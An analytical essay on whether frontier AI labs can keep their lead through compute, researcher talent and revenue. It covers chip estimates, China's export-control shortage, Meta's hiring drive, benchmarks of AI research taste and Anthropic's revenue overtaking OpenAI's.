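The estimates for OpenAI and Google DeepMind have such wide, overlapping ranges that either could have had the most compute. OpenAI is the only one of the five to have published the electrical power of its data centres over several years, which Epoch AI converts into chips using Nvidia's sales in each period. The estimate for Anthropic depends on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, against OpenAI's own 1.9. OpenAI had an obvious interest in understating its rival's capacity, but the gap in cloud spending was even bigger. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion in 2025, 42% of OpenAI's $16.3 billion. That may overstate the gap in compute, because Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year and uses cheaper chips from Amazon and Google. By these measures,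 OpenAI had between 1.4 and 2.4 times as much compute as Anthropic.

Anthropic has since expanded quickly. Its spending on compute reportedly doubled from about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6 billion in the second, and You puts it at nearly $10 billion in the third. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. Because newer chips do more per dollar, Epoch AI expects OpenAI's capacity to more than triple. SpaceXAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents by the middle of the year, nearly double its December figure. The growth of Google DeepMind and Meta in 2026 is harder to estimate because neither parent company says how much of its compute goes to its AI lab.

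Labs' ranking by compute doesn't match their ranking by model quality. In December 2025 Anthropic was third in compute, yet Second Thoughts reports a near-consensus among insiders around that time that it had pulled ahead where it mattered. Meta had almost as much compute as Anthropic but has never produced a leading general-purpose model, which Second Thoughts attributes to dysfunction and turnover among Meta's leaders. A lab with about half as much compute as a rival can evidently make up the difference by using its chips better.

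### Using, renting and owning

The table shows what labs use, but OpenAI and Anthropic own hardly any of their chips and rent from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own over 70% of the world's AI compute. Their share rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

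Google alone owns the equivalent of 5 million H100s, about a quarter of the world's AI compute, but its AI lab gets only part of that. About half of Google's AI compute serves its cloud business, whose customers include Anthropic, and Google's advertising and search systems use some of the rest. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind gets 46% of the chips Google has running, with a range of 32% to 67%. Meta also splits its chips between its AI lab and the systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see.

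Renting lets a lab expand much faster than its own money would allow. In November 2025, when Anthropic's revenue was less than $9 billion a year, it announced $50 billion of new infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) explains that outside investors have since lent nearly that much to separate companies that buy the chips or build the data centres. Anthropic's lease payments will help repay the loans. Google and the chipmaker Broadcom, which both profit when more of Google's chips are used, have promised to cover some of the losses if the payments stop.

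But a renter depends on companies that may also be its competitors. Once existing contracts end, Google could give more of its chips to its own lab, and Anthropic would then have to outbid other customers for replacements. Chip rental prices rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, so replacements could be expensive.

### How quickly early chips stop mattering

Suppose a lab's fleet of chips quadruples every year. The chips it has today will make up a quarter of the fleet in one year, a sixteenth in two and a sixty-fourth, or 1.6%, in three. At the same growth rate, a follower with half as many chips as the leader will have as many as the leader has now in six months. The general formula is:

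months behind = 12 × log(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute) ÷ log(yearly growth)

The table applies this illustrative arithmetic to three growth rates, assuming that the leader and the follower both grow at the rate shown.

| Yearly growth | Today's chips as a share of the fleet in three years | Value of a twofold lead | Value of a tenfold lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 1.6% | 6 months | 20 months |
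| 2.5 times | 6.4% | 9 months | 30 months |
| 1.5 times | 30% | 21 months | 68 months |

At fourfold growth, a lab that had the most chips in 2026 gets almost no direct benefit from them in 2029. Their lasting value comes from how the lab used them. A good model brings in revenue to buy later chips and can help with research on the next model. The lab also learns from its experiments which methods fail, and a rival can't easily learn that from the finished product.

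Old chips can still earn money, though. AI companies had expected to replace their chips after three to five years, but rental prices for four-year-old H100s have risen sharply because there was enough demand to use every available chip. Meanwhile, newer chips have improved more than a count of H100-equivalents shows. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw compute grew only 2.6-fold. Early chips therefore stay useful for longer than many people expected, but they provide a shrinking share of a lab's capacity.

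If compute grows fourfold a year, OpenAI's compute lead over Anthropic at the end of 2025 was worth only about three to eight months, depending on whether one compares their power capacity or their cloud bills. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's chips should be about 20 months behind. Yet most measurements have put open-weight and Chinese developers only four to seven months behind.

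Much of the difference probably comes from better algorithms, which the arithmetic leaves out. Followers pick up many of the same improvements as leaders. Davidson estimated that effective compute, which counts both chips and algorithms, grows tenfold a year. At that rate, a follower with a tenth of the leader's chips is 12 months behind. If distillation cuts the compute the follower needs by a factor of four, the lag falls to about five months.

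Because the factor of four is a guess, this result's close match to the observed lag is suspicious. The compute estimates cover a lab's whole fleet, but a small lab with few customers can devote a larger share of its chips to training. Benchmark scores tend to overstate followers' abilities, and the usual lag estimates are backward-looking. For Chinese labs, scaling01's forward-looking estimates of 9 to 11 months are closer to the lag we would expect from the chips alone. The arithmetic also assumes that the follower's fleet grows as fast as the leader's. If it grows more slowly, the follower will take longer to catch up.

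### What limits a widening lead

Anthropic and OpenAI have been able to grow faster than the rest of the industry because other companies use most of the world's AI compute. The two labs had 15% to 20% of the total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The rest runs everything from smaller language models to the systems that recommend videos. The essay calculates how long this headroom would last if the two labs started with 20% and quadrupled their compute each year while the world's total tripled:

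share after *t* years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^*t*

Their share would double to 40% in about two and a half years and pass 80% within five. The room for further gains would run out sooner if Google, Meta and SpaceXAI were expanding at the same speed. After that, the leading labs could not keep growing faster than the supply of new chips. The essay estimates that keeping up fourfold growth would then require global spending on AI chips and data centres to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Only an economy that AI was already transforming could afford that for long.

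Supply is growing more slowly than the labs' recent pace. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Emberson's figure of 3.3-fold a year is for the total stock since 2022 and includes a surge in 2023. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the total stock will eventually slow to that rate too.

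Slower growth in compute makes a new lead harder to build but helps an existing one last. In the table above, having twice as much compute puts a lab six months ahead when everyone's compute quadruples each year, and nine months ahead when it grows 2.5-fold. At 1.5-fold growth, the same lead would be about 20 months. A compute lead could therefore become more durable during a long transition, if some lab still has one when the headroom runs out.

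Large projects also take longer to build. Epoch AI estimated how much time passes between a decision to add compute and its use.

| Investment in compute | What the lab or its suppliers must do | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Less than $30 million | Rent chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | About half a year |
| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Build a very large data centre or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
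| $30 billion | Substantially upgrade a chip factory | About 2 years |
| $300 billion | Build a new cutting-edge chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

Each tenfold increase in scale adds roughly a year to a project's lead time. Investors prefer to see what one round of spending earns before committing to the next, so longer projects also mean longer waits between rounds. OpenAI's compute was worth about $15 billion at the time and was estimated to be growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it until about 2035.

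The slowdown hasn't arrived yet, since OpenAI planned to triple its spending on compute in 2026. Builders have found ways to save time. xAI finished the first part of its Colossus data centre in 122 days, whereas a project of that size normally takes one to two years. Several developers who already had land and power connections are building five sites for Anthropic at the same time. But chip factories are hard to speed up in the same way, so lead times may matter more once data centres no longer hold the labs back.

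Chip supply is another constraint. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that output of AI chips in 2025 was limited by shortages of high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory that sits beside the processor) and advanced packaging (which joins the two into one unit), not by the factories that make the processors. Second Thoughts cites a forecast that AI will use more than half of all memory production in 2026 and 69% in 2027. That would leave little memory to divert from phones and laptops, so a lab with more money than its rivals may have to wait a year or more to turn it into chips.

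When compute is scarce, the labs that ordered early have an advantage. In April 2026, OpenAI told investors that its compute gave it an edge over Anthropic, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). The following week, Anthropic announced a deal with Amazon for up to 5 gigawatts, more than three times the total capacity it was thought to have in December. Anthropic's total commitments have since passed OpenAI's. Much of that spending is years away, so OpenAI may still have more chips running now, but it can no longer count on having more in the future.

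### The barrier to newcomers

Scale protects the leading labs as a group, though it hasn't let any one of them pull far ahead. For a few tens of millions of dollars, a company can still rent enough chips for a training run about the size of the one behind DeepSeek-V3, a leading open-weight model of late 2024. But competing at today's frontier costs billions, and only five American companies have spent that much.

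A start-up with a brilliant method would still need chips to use it at scale. A frontier lab could presumably copy the method at least as quickly as DeepSeek reproduced o1. The start-up would need one to three years to build a large data centre, and by then the incumbents would probably be using its method on far more chips. It could rent chips instead, if any cloud company had enough to spare. Keeping the method secret would probably gain it only a few months.

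Because data centres take years to build, a company trying to catch up has to order enough chips to match the fleet the leader will have when they open. Suppose the leader's fleet quadruples every year and the follower's data centres take two years to build. To match the leader at opening, the follower would have to order 16 times as many chips as the leader has today.

Lenders charge higher interest on riskier loans, which adds to a newcomer's costs. Investors accepted 5.75% interest on the main part of the debt for Anthropic's chips because Broadcom had promised to cover losses. They demanded 8.5% on a smaller part without that promise. The smaller part is also repaid last, so the promise explains only some of the difference. A start-up without Anthropic's revenue or Broadcom's support would presumably pay even more.

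xAI shows that a newcomer can get past the barrier if it has enough money. Musk founded the company in 2023, and by the end of 2025 it had more than 600,000 H100-equivalents. Second Thoughts nonetheless judged it an unimportant player with key staff leaving. xAI had bought its way into the top five for compute without producing a model that many people preferred.

### When compute changes hands

In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to lease all of Colossus 1 and part of the newer Colossus 2 to Anthropic, a direct competitor of its own AI lab, xAI. Colossus 1 contains more than 220,000 chips, equivalent to about 280,000 H100s, or nearly a quarter of the compute Anthropic was using five months earlier. According to Second Thoughts, xAI could not use the site itself. Anthropic badly needed it because its customers wanted more than it could supply.

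Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for access to chips that were already running, which saved it the one to two years it would have needed to build a similar site. SpaceX can spend that money on more chips. Epoch AI forecasts that Colossus 2 will grow from about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026 to around 1.8 million by early 2027.

Google owns more AI compute than anyone else, yet it agreed to rent 110,000 chips from SpaceX for $920 million a month, starting in October 2026. If these are Nvidia's Blackwell chips, as Epoch AI presumes, Google will pay about $4.50 an hour per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI estimates that the contracts Meta signed in 2025 cost $1.20 to $1.50 on the same basis. The contracts may differ in length and in what they include, but a threefold difference suggests that chips already in operation had become very valuable.

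These deals weaken the link between having compute early and being ahead later. A lab with popular products but too few chips can rent them from a rival that has more than it needs. This works only while owners would rather collect rent than use the chips themselves. If AI researchers running on those chips became valuable enough, owners would have good reason to stop renting them out, and labs that depend on renting could run short just when compute mattered most.

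### China's shortage

Chinese companies can't easily fix a compute shortage by renting or buying more, because American export controls restrict both the best chips and the machines that make them. Epoch AI estimates that all Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, a share that had fallen over time. That is a little over 1 million H100-equivalents, considerably less than OpenAI alone was using. The estimate leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad and smuggled chips, of which there may have been more than 100,000 in 2024.

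One of China's largest AI data centres is Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated its capacity from satellite images. They counted the cooling units on each building to estimate how much electricity the servers could use, then used Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were probably inside. Their estimate was about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones. Each 910C has about three-quarters of the computing power of Nvidia's H100, while Nvidia's recent B200 and B300 each have about two and a half times that of an H100.

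The whole Horinger site has an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of Colossus 2 and less than OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2023. A fleet of that size, growing fourfold each year, would take nearly two years to reach the current size of Colossus 2. This comparison overstates the gap between US and Chinese labs, though, because a Chinese lab can use several sites, and at least two others are probably about as large as Horinger.

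The Horinger site grew quickly at first, from 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025 to 81,000 in August 2026, but Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects only 141,000 by early 2028. The site gets about half as much computing from each megawatt as OpenAI or Anthropic did in 2025, so it needs more buildings and power to do the same amount of computing. Electricity isn't the main problem, since China has plenty of it.

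Chip production is a more serious limit. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reported that Huawei had put off selling its AI chips abroad because it couldn't make enough for China. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei's products to improve substantially by 2030 but think the company is unlikely to catch up with Nvidia.

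Memory is Huawei's main bottleneck for now. Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and Epoch AI expects this to fall to 11 times by 2028 as Chinese factories expand. But over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia. Huawei hopes to make up for its less advanced factories by stacking circuits, but its first AI chip with this design isn't due until 2030.

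Until recently, Chinese labs could get around the shortage by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 now requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). The rule targets this rented compute, which the 5% figure does not include. Its effect will depend on how well American officials can identify who is using data centres abroad.

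Moonshot, which made Kimi K3, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses overseas access completely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A lab's best model falls further behind the frontier every month until the next one comes out, which adds an average of three months to the lag when releases are six months apart and six months when they are a year apart. If each new model were as close to the frontier on release as before, Moonshot's average lag would therefore grow by about three months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that Chinese models may lag by up to nine months, only two months more than their average between 2023 and late 2025.

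## Talent: what hiring the best researchers buys, and whether AI replaces it

At the end of 2025, Meta had almost as much compute as Anthropic but much weaker models. It had already decided that its staff were largely responsible for the gap, and had spent much of that year hiring new people.

### What a strong researcher adds

Labs use most of their research compute on experiments, and researchers use the word "taste" for skill at choosing which ones to run. *TastyBench*, a forum post about measuring taste in AI models, separates strategic taste, which is picking the right problem, from tactical taste, which is picking a good way to tackle it. A team whose taste lets it reach a result with half as many experiments gets as much from its chips as an ordinary team gets from twice as many.

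Labs pay so much for top researchers because good research decisions can save a lot of money on compute. Anthropic's spending on compute reached an annual rate of almost $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. As an illustration, suppose half of that goes to research, as at OpenAI in 2025. A researcher whose choices save 1% of that research spending would be worth about $200 million a year. At a lab with a tenth of the budget, the same person would save about $20 million. The labs with the most compute can therefore outbid the others, and researchers tend to join them.

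Strong researchers also know a lot that nobody has written down, such as which promising methods failed at scale or which small fixes rescued a training run. A rival may have to hire one of them to find out. And well-known researchers attract others. Jeff Dean, one of Google's best-known engineers, started a lab called Discovery Loop in August 2026 with three other prominent people from Google.

### Why it leaks

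A lab can sign a five-year contract for chips, but its researchers can leave whenever they like. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered in California, where the law voids almost any clause that stops an employee from joining a competitor. Trade-secret law still forbids departing researchers to take code or documents, but it does much less to stop them from using their experience. For example, it's hard to prove that someone skipped an approach because it had failed at a former employer.

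Labs mostly keep people with money, often in shares that employees receive over about four years. A rival can offer to replace the shares a recruit would lose, which makes recruiting expensive but not impossible. A five-year transition would outlast most of these grants, so a lab would have to persuade many of its researchers to stay before the transition ended.

A researcher who changes labs takes their future judgement and much of the old lab's knowledge to the new one, while the old lab keeps the results of their past work. Moves between labs therefore tend to even out what the labs know, even when equal numbers go each way. Epoch AI notes that researchers move in both directions, such as from OpenAI to the smaller French lab Mistral and from universities to labs with far more compute.

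A recruit's knowledge also goes out of date. If research speeds up and people change jobs no more often than they do now, followers will learn less from the people they hire. Kokotajlo made the same argument about spies.

### Meta's hiring drive

Meta's Llama 4, released in April 2025, flopped. Meta later admitted using specialised, unreleased versions of the model to get better benchmark scores, according to *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026). In June Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale AI, which supplies training data, and made Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, its first chief AI officer. The price was almost as much as OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in all of 2025, though it bought a stake in a business as well as an executive. Wang and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, then offered researchers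 at rival labs packages, including shares, that reportedly reached hundreds of millions of dollars. The recruits joined a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs.

Two researchers Meta had recruited from OpenAI went back within about a month, and Yann LeCun, who had founded Meta's AI research lab in 2013, left at the end of 2025 to start a company. Weiss (2026) wrote in *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark* that staff felt "whiplashed" by the reorganisation. In March 2026 Zuckerberg set up another AI unit outside Wang's control, and some of the engineers assigned to it ended up doing tedious data collection. Many people saw the new unit as a sign that Zuckerberg was hedging his bet on Wang.

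The first model from Wang's unit, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026. By Meta's own figures, it was competitive but not ahead. It scored 89.5% on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, against 92.7% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, 92.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 94.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. It beat all three on a difficult health benchmark, scoring 42.8%. Meta conceded that it was behind in coding and long autonomous tasks, the skills that matter most for AI research.

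Version 1.1 followed in July. Meta said the new version beat Google's latest Gemini at coding and reasoning, but compared it only with older models from OpenAI and Anthropic. On one coding leaderboard, it ranked behind both companies' current flagships. Murphy's Financial Times article *Inside Alexandr Wang's bid to revive Meta's AI edge* called Muse Spark Meta's most credible model yet but reported lingering doubts that Wang could close the gap.

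By September Meta was claiming to have caught up. The strongest version of its Muse Spark 1.3, at first available only to selected partners, scored 62 on Artificial Analysis's index, behind only Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 (24/7 Wall St., *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall*, 2026). Two days later Artificial Analysis added harder tasks to the index and gave more weight to private tests that developers can't train for (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Scores from before and after the change are not comparable, but Meta did well on the new version too. In October its larger model, Muse Wonder Full, scored 56, level with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and between GPT-6 Astra at 53 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 (Chen, *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI*, 2026). Given what happened with Llama 4, a good result on private tests is more convincing than the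 earlier score of 62.

It doesn't put Meta level with the leaders, though. GPT-6 Astra held the record on Epoch AI's broader index at the time, and the Chinese model Kimi K3 had also looked much closer to the frontier on the Artificial Analysis index than on Epoch's. Anthropic and OpenAI both released stronger flagships in November. Meta's release that month was a small model, Muse Ember, which matched Claude Haiku 5.5 at about a third of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026).

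About fifteen months after hiring Wang, Meta had gone from a flop to near the top of one respected index. It is unclear how much of that came from the new researchers, because much else changed. Its AI lab's compute quadrupled during 2025, and Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) says the company trained its October models at Prometheus, a new gigawatt-scale data centre. Meta also had new managers and a close link with a data supplier, and it started from a low point, where fixing known mistakes could bring quick gains.

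A figure from Meta partly separates what researchers contribute from what compute contributes. Meta says its new methods match the abilities of a Llama 4 model with less than a tenth of the compute. At the rate Davidson estimated for the previous decade, better algorithms would take about two and a half years to save that much, but Meta released its new model a year after the Llama 4 one. However, the figure is Meta's own, and if Llama 4 was unusually inefficient, much of the saving came from catching up with what other labs already did, which people who had worked at those labs would be well placed to help with.

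Even so, the leading labs' advantage in researchers and know-how, built up over years, kept a very rich follower away from the front for less than a year and a half. The follower's spending brought it close to the leaders, but it did not overtake them.

### Strong researchers with fewer chips

DeepSeek has stayed fairly close to the frontier with much less compute and much lower pay. In April 2026, DeepSeek estimated that its V4 model was three to six months behind the leaders, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, by Epoch AI's figures, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Adjusted for China's lower cost of living, pay at the American labs is about twice as high. Epoch AI guesses that this gap partly explains why the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who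 go to American institutions stay.

DeepSeek has therefore done well without matching American pay, which suggests that the most expensive hires may buy a lead of only months. But US agencies allege that DeepSeek trained on American models, which may have made up for a weaker team. Or its team may be as good as any in America and cheaper to employ. The pay figures also cover only junior staff, and a few exceptional senior people could matter more than everyone else.

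Well-known researchers have also founded their own labs, which start with far fewer chips than the frontier labs. The table's information on these new labs' compute draws on notes by the forecasting company FutureSearch.

| Lab | Founders | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, and others | A partnership with Nvidia, from July 2026, to install its Vera Rubin systems |
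| Thinking Machines Lab | Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, and others | At least 1 gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems, with installation planned for early 2027 |
| Discovery Loop | Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le | Supplied at first by Google Cloud; median forecast of 0.21 gigawatts |
| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver, formerly of Google DeepMind | A large cluster from Google Cloud, under a deal signed in June 2026 |
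| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun and others | Rented mainly from the cloud company Nebius; no contract of a stated size by mid-October 2026 |

A famous founder can evidently get chips. AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in its first large funding round, and Nvidia promised Thinking Machines a gigawatt of computing capacity when the lab was about a year old. But that gigawatt is about half of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025, and it will arrive more than a year later, by which time OpenAI's capacity should have more than tripled. Discovery Loop's forecast of 0.21 gigawatts is about a ninth of OpenAI's 2025 capacity.

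Rivals can also easily hire people away from the new labs. Thinking Machines lost one co-founder to Meta in 2025 and two more to OpenAI in January 2026. FutureSearch gives about a 25% chance that a bigger company will absorb Reflection AI, another new lab, mainly to get its staff.

The best argument for backing these labs is the success of Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers founded in 2021 and which now earns more than OpenAI. A leading training run cost millions of dollars then and costs far more now, so a similar group would need support from a cloud company or chipmaker almost from the start.

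### AI that designs experiments

Over a transition of several years, AI could take over much of what these researchers do. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is the most direct test of this. Jaffe and Sherburn built eight research tasks, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts, and gave each participant 40 hours on one H100 chip. Participants chose the experiments and interpreted the results. A separate AI programmer, the same one for everybody, wrote the code and ran the experiments, so no participant could win by being a better programmer.

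They recruited 24 human experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two attempted each task, without AI help in designing experiments, and the best attempt became the standard for the models. The main measure is a ratio:

compute multiplier = chip hours the expert needed ÷ chip hours the model needed, for the same score

The multiplier is the time an expert takes to reach a given score divided by the time the model takes, so if the expert takes 40 hours and the model takes 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models tested, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37. An average attempt cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

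Recent models are getting to a good answer much faster, but the quality of their final results is still improving at the old rate. It has doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023.

The tasks were also easier for AI than real research is. Each gave the participant a problem to solve and a quick, reliable score, whereas researchers at a frontier lab often have to decide what to work on and how to tell whether it worked. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four of the tasks, the multipliers of the two models they tested fell by about half, although four tasks are too few to be sure of the effect. The experts were also better at judging whether an improvement was real. The strongest experts measured how much results varied by chance and ignored gains smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

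Jaffe and Sherburn used an AI model to check 540 of the models' final submissions for originality and found none with a genuinely new component. The human experts' submissions had none either, and most of them combined published methods, as the better model runs did. The test shows that AI can do the work of a good experimentalist, but it provides little evidence about whether AI can replace the rare person who comes up with something like the Transformer.

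Suppose a lab's researchers are twice as good at designing experiments as a rival's. At the current pace, models improve that much in three months. If the rival can buy the latest model and use it in place of its weaker researchers, the first lab's advantage in this kind of work could disappear within a few releases.

Researchers at the leading labs are already handing more of their work to AI. At the prices an outside customer would pay, the cost of the coding agents that OpenAI's researchers use is about doubling every month, according to Epoch AI. That can't last long, since a year of monthly doubling would mean a 4,096-fold increase. It also measures how much AI the researchers use, not how much they get done with it. But it suggests that a researcher's output will depend more and more on how much compute the employer can spare for agents, which would put a new lab with famous founders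 but few chips at a disadvantage.

### AI that judges ideas

Models do much worse when they have to judge which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by Claude, discuss disagreements with a partner, and then revise their scores. They kept 92 pairs of proposals in which the researchers were confident one was clearly better. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher. Guessing would get 50%, and almost all the other models' results were statistically hard to tell apart from that.

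Being good at other work doesn't seem to help models here. Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored near chance, though both were at the frontier on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten percentage points, so the models' ranking means little. But nothing in these results resembles the doubling every three months in TasteVal.

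A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* objected that the humans could discuss their answers and the models couldn't. Before discussion, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. The test also measures agreement with experts, not how well the projects turned out, so a model could be marked wrong for choosing the better project. Fable 5 scored higher, at 69%, on pairs of proposals that addressed different questions, so its low overall score may come partly from giving too much weight to how directly a proposal answers its assigned question.

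Evidence from real work is mixed. *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack* describes an Anthropic study that compared the next steps researchers took with ones its models proposed. Claude Opus 4.7's suggestion was judged better half the time, and Claude Mythos's 60% of the time. But proposing the next step in a project already under way is closer to what TasteVal measures than to choosing the project. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) found that GPT-6.2 Astra could solve extremely hard problems but still struggled to work out what its user wanted, so somebody has to set the problem up well to get the benefit.

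### Fewer people, or more valuable ones

One reading of this evidence is that automation will make human talent matter less. If any lab can rent a model that designs experiments better than its own staff do, employing hundreds of excellent experimentalists stops being an advantage, and the lab with the most chips to run the experiments wins. Meta would then look like it had paid heavily for skills that would soon cost much less.

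Automation might instead make a few people far more valuable, because whoever chooses the problems would direct all the experiments that agents run. In the earlier illustration, a researcher who saved 1% of Anthropic's research compute was worth $200 million a year. If spending on compute grows another fourfold, the same 1% will be worth $800 million a year.

For now, both seem partly right, about different kinds of work. Models have caught up with experts at tactical taste, at least on small, well-defined problems, but have shown no comparable progress at strategic taste. A lab's lead in talent would then depend on fewer people, making it more fragile, because a rival would need to recruit five people instead of five hundred, and they would be free to leave under California law. But those people would have a strong reason to stay wherever they could direct the most compute.

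The second reading also holds only until AI can choose research problems as well as the best people. After that, a lead in human talent is worth only what it has already helped to build. If Kokotajlo is right that AI research will probably be fully automated in 2027, the researchers Meta hired in 2025 will have had about two years to contribute. On Erdil's median date of 2040, a lab would have to keep recruiting and retaining such people for another fourteen years.

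## Market position: whether customers and revenue keep a leader ahead

Labs pay for researchers and chips with money from customers and investors. The lab with the best model could therefore stay ahead by attracting customers and spending the revenue on compute for a still better model. If this widened the gap with each new model, a small lead in 2026 could become a large one by the end of the transition.

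Dario Amodei gave Patel a simplified example of a lab's finances. The lab pays $100 billion a year for compute. Half the compute serves customers and brings in $150 billion, the other half is used for training, and the lab makes a $50 billion profit. Every lab has to do a good deal of both, because a lab that stopped training would soon lose its customers to better models, and one that served no customers couldn't raise money for the next year's chips.

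Anthropic's actual figures favour the loop even more. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports them from the S-1, the prospectus a company files before selling shares to the public. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.28 billion, 14 times as much as a year earlier, while the cost of running models for customers rose only 2.35-fold, to $2.4 billion. Each dollar spent on serving customers therefore brought in nearly $7, compared with $3 in Amodei's example. Anthropic spent another $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research, so most of its compute budget went towards future models.

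A lead in revenue buys only a limited lead in compute. When every lab's compute quadruples each year, having twice as much money for chips puts a lab about six months ahead. Large data centres also take years to build, so this year's sales may not add compute until well into the transition. And followers can get money elsewhere. Google and Meta can fund their labs from advertising, and OpenAI has relied heavily on investors. OpenAI made an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its latest quarter (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*).

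### How Anthropic overtook OpenAI

OpenAI had the best early position of any lab. It started the AI boom with ChatGPT in 2022, and in both 2024 and 2025 Anthropic's cloud bill was just over 40% of OpenAI's, according to Epoch AI. Yet in the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion. (Annualised revenue, or the run rate, is recent sales projected over a full year.)

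The table shows how Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue run rates changed. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) gives Anthropic's figure for May, and TMTPost's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026) gives its increase during October. PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures for August and the end of 2025.

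| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $9 billion | About $20 billion |
| End of March 2026 | $30 billion | No figure |
| Late May 2026 | $47 billion | No figure |
| Mid-August 2026 | No figure | More than $40 billion |
| End of September 2026 | About $71 billion | About $50 billion |
| End of October 2026 | About $81 billion | No figure |
| End of November 2026 | No figure | About $50 billion |

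The two columns are not directly comparable, because the companies count sales through cloud partners such as Amazon and Microsoft differently. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, illustrates the difference with the example of a customer who pays a cloud provider $100 for an AI service. Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and list the provider's cut as an expense, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. If the provider's cut were $20, Anthropic would report $100 of revenue and OpenAI $80, although both would keep the same amount. Both methods comply with American accounting rules, and the choice depends partly on which company controls the relationship with the customer.

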